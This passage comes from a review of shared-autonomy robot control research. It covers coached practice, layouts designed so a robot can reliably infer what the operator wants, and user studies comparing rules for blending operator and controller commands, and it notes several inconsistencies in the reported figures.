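| Lap time (s) | −11 | −29 |
| Jerk (lower means smoother driving) | +2.1 | −6.6 |
| Times crossing a lane line or leaving the track | −3.4 | −33.5 |

The differences in lap time, smoothness and lane crossings were statistically significant, but the difference in completed laps was not. This suggests that practising with help can improve how people perform without it, at least in the short term. The evidence is stronger than Broad and colleagues' lander result because both groups in this study practised for the same amount of time.

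But the study doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing the right skill. The comparison group practised without any help, and no group received coaching on a randomly chosen skill, which might have worked just as well. The final laps also came straight after practice, so they don't show whether the improvement lasted.

People's opinions during practice were a poor guide to what they learned. One participant didn't feel any better during steering practice but was convinced afterwards that their steering had improved. Participants found the coaching more challenging than the general help, but about equally helpful. A designer who adjusted the controller to make practice feel easier could remove the challenge that helps people learn.

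### Rearranging the workspace

The same controller can do well or badly depending on where the objects are. Most researchers treat the layout as fixed, but Tung, Luebbers and colleagues (2024) searched for layouts that make people's goals easier to predict from their movements. *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Tung, Gupta and colleagues, July 2026) extended this approach to operators with unsteady hands.

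Their controller infers the goal in much the same way as Dragan and Srinivasa's. The method looks for a layout where the true goal stands out by more than the operator's unsteadiness is likely to hide. For two equally likely objects and a 95% guarantee, leaving out a scaling constant, the condition is

$$\Delta - 1.645\,\sigma_\Delta > 0$$

where Δ is the extra distance the operator would have to cover if they wanted the other object, and σ_Δ is the standard deviation of that distance due to unsteady steering.

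Suppose a cup and a bottle are both 40 centimetres from the gripper. The operator wants the cup and has moved the gripper 20 centimetres towards it, with a typical error of 3 centimetres in each direction.

| Angle between the objects | Extra distance for the bottle (Δ) | Allowance for unsteadiness (1.645 σ_Δ) | Remaining margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 14.6 cm | 7.0 cm | 7.7 cm |
| 10° | 0.6 cm | 1.7 cm | −1.1 cm |

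The guarantee holds when the objects are 60 degrees apart but not when they are 10 degrees apart, because an unsteady movement towards the cup could then easily look like one towards the bottle. The method requires a larger allowance when there are more objects, and it checks every pair.

The guarantee covers only whether the controller ranks the right goal first at the end of the observed movement. It doesn't cover whether the robot then grasps the object, or any decisions the controller makes earlier, although the tested system acts as soon as one goal reaches a probability of 90%. It also assumes that the true goal is on the list, that the operator doesn't change their mind, and that they steer straight towards the goal apart from random errors. An operator who went around an obstacle would violate the last assumption.

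Tung and colleagues tested the method in six simulated scenes, with operators that steered just as the theory assumes. In the five scenes with two to five objects, the remaining margin was positive and the best layout led to the right goal every time, while random layouts did so 88–100% of the time.

In the scene with eight objects, none of the layouts found had a positive margin, so the guarantee didn't apply. The paper's table lists 54% accuracy for the best layout and 25% for random ones, but its text gives 97% and 67%. The improvement is about 30 percentage points either way, but if the table is right, the assistant would pick the wrong object nearly half the time and be of little use.

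Arranging objects to help the controller may also be worse for the person. People tend to keep similar things together, such as tea bags, and separating them could make each one harder to find. Tung and colleagues demonstrated the system on real tasks such as making tea, but they still plan to study how it affects users.

Almost any method of goal inference can look good in a test with widely spaced objects, so a comparison between methods should use the same object layouts for each.

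### Varying only the protocol

A fair comparison of protocols would keep the task, operators, controller and information the same and change only the rule that combines the operator's and controller's inputs. Otherwise, a rule may appear better because of something else, such as the eye tracker in Genua and colleagues' study.

Many studies compare a new method only with manual control and full autonomy. *Learning Multimodal AI Algorithms for Amplifying Limited User Input into High-dimensional Control* (2025) does this in a study with 23 people. Such a comparison can show that sharing control helps, but not which way of sharing it is best.

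Other studies focus on communication. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) had 12 people use plain teleoperation, ordinary blending, and blending with guidance added to communicate with the operator. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), 25 people compared interfaces with and without visual or auditory feedback. These designs help separate the effect of communication from that of the control rule.

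McMahan and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison of protocols, since IDA and the always-active controller used the same diffusion model. But only IDA had an expert's estimate of each action's value.

The 14-person study in *SAPS* is closer still. Each participant used the same pretrained policy with three rules for combining commands, without being told which was active. The researchers balanced the order of tasks and rules to cancel out practice effects. One participant couldn't complete the real-arm tests because of equipment problems.

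| | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Operator alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Cosine rule | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% |

The choice of rule mattered in simulation, where equal blending did no better than the operator alone. One task required a long movement directly opposite to the policy's, so the operator's and policy's commands largely cancelled out. On the real arm, all three rules did significantly better than the operator alone.

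The best rule also changed, from the cosine rule in simulation to takeover on the real arm. The tasks were different too (placing cups on plates and objects in drawers in simulation, stacking cups and taking a pen out of a cup on the real arm), so it is hard to tell whether the robot or the task caused the change. The change could also be due to chance, since the researchers compared each rule's success rate only with that of unaided steering.

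The real-arm percentages also need some caution. Thirteen people making three attempts at each of two tasks would give 78 attempts per rule, but no whole number of successes out of 78 comes to 77.4%. Some attempts may have been missing or counted differently.

Preference mostly matched success in this study. In simulation, 7 of 14 people ranked the cosine rule first and 6 ranked takeover first. On the real arm, 6 of 13 ranked takeover first and nobody ranked unaided steering first. Operators also reported less workload with assistance, except with equal blending in simulation. In a separate case study, one experienced user with quadriplegia, working at home, did at least as well with assistance as with unaided steering, and took less time.

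*Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) uses a similar design with 12 people, who worked with manual control, a fixed 50/50 blend, a blend based on confidence in the operator's intention, and the new method. Each of the six possible orders of the three assisted methods appeared twice. Half of the 192 trials used situations outside the training distribution, which is a good way to test whether a rule works beyond familiar cases.

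All of these rules are forms of blending or takeover, though. No study yet seems to have used human participants to compare a gate, minimal correction and blending while keeping everything else the same.

Such a study could give all three protocols the same learned estimate of how good each action is. The gate would block any command whose value was too low. Minimal correction would replace that command with the nearest acceptable action, and blending would average it with the best one. The researchers would have to choose comparable settings, for example by adjusting each protocol until crashes were equally rare, and then compare success, workload and sense of control. A final test without help would show what people had learned.

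A controller trained for blending may be badly suited to a gate, so using the same controller for both protocols could put one at a disadvantage. Training a separate controller for each would avoid that, but a better result might then come from the training instead of the protocol. A convincing study would probably have to compare the protocols both with a shared controller and with separately trained ones.
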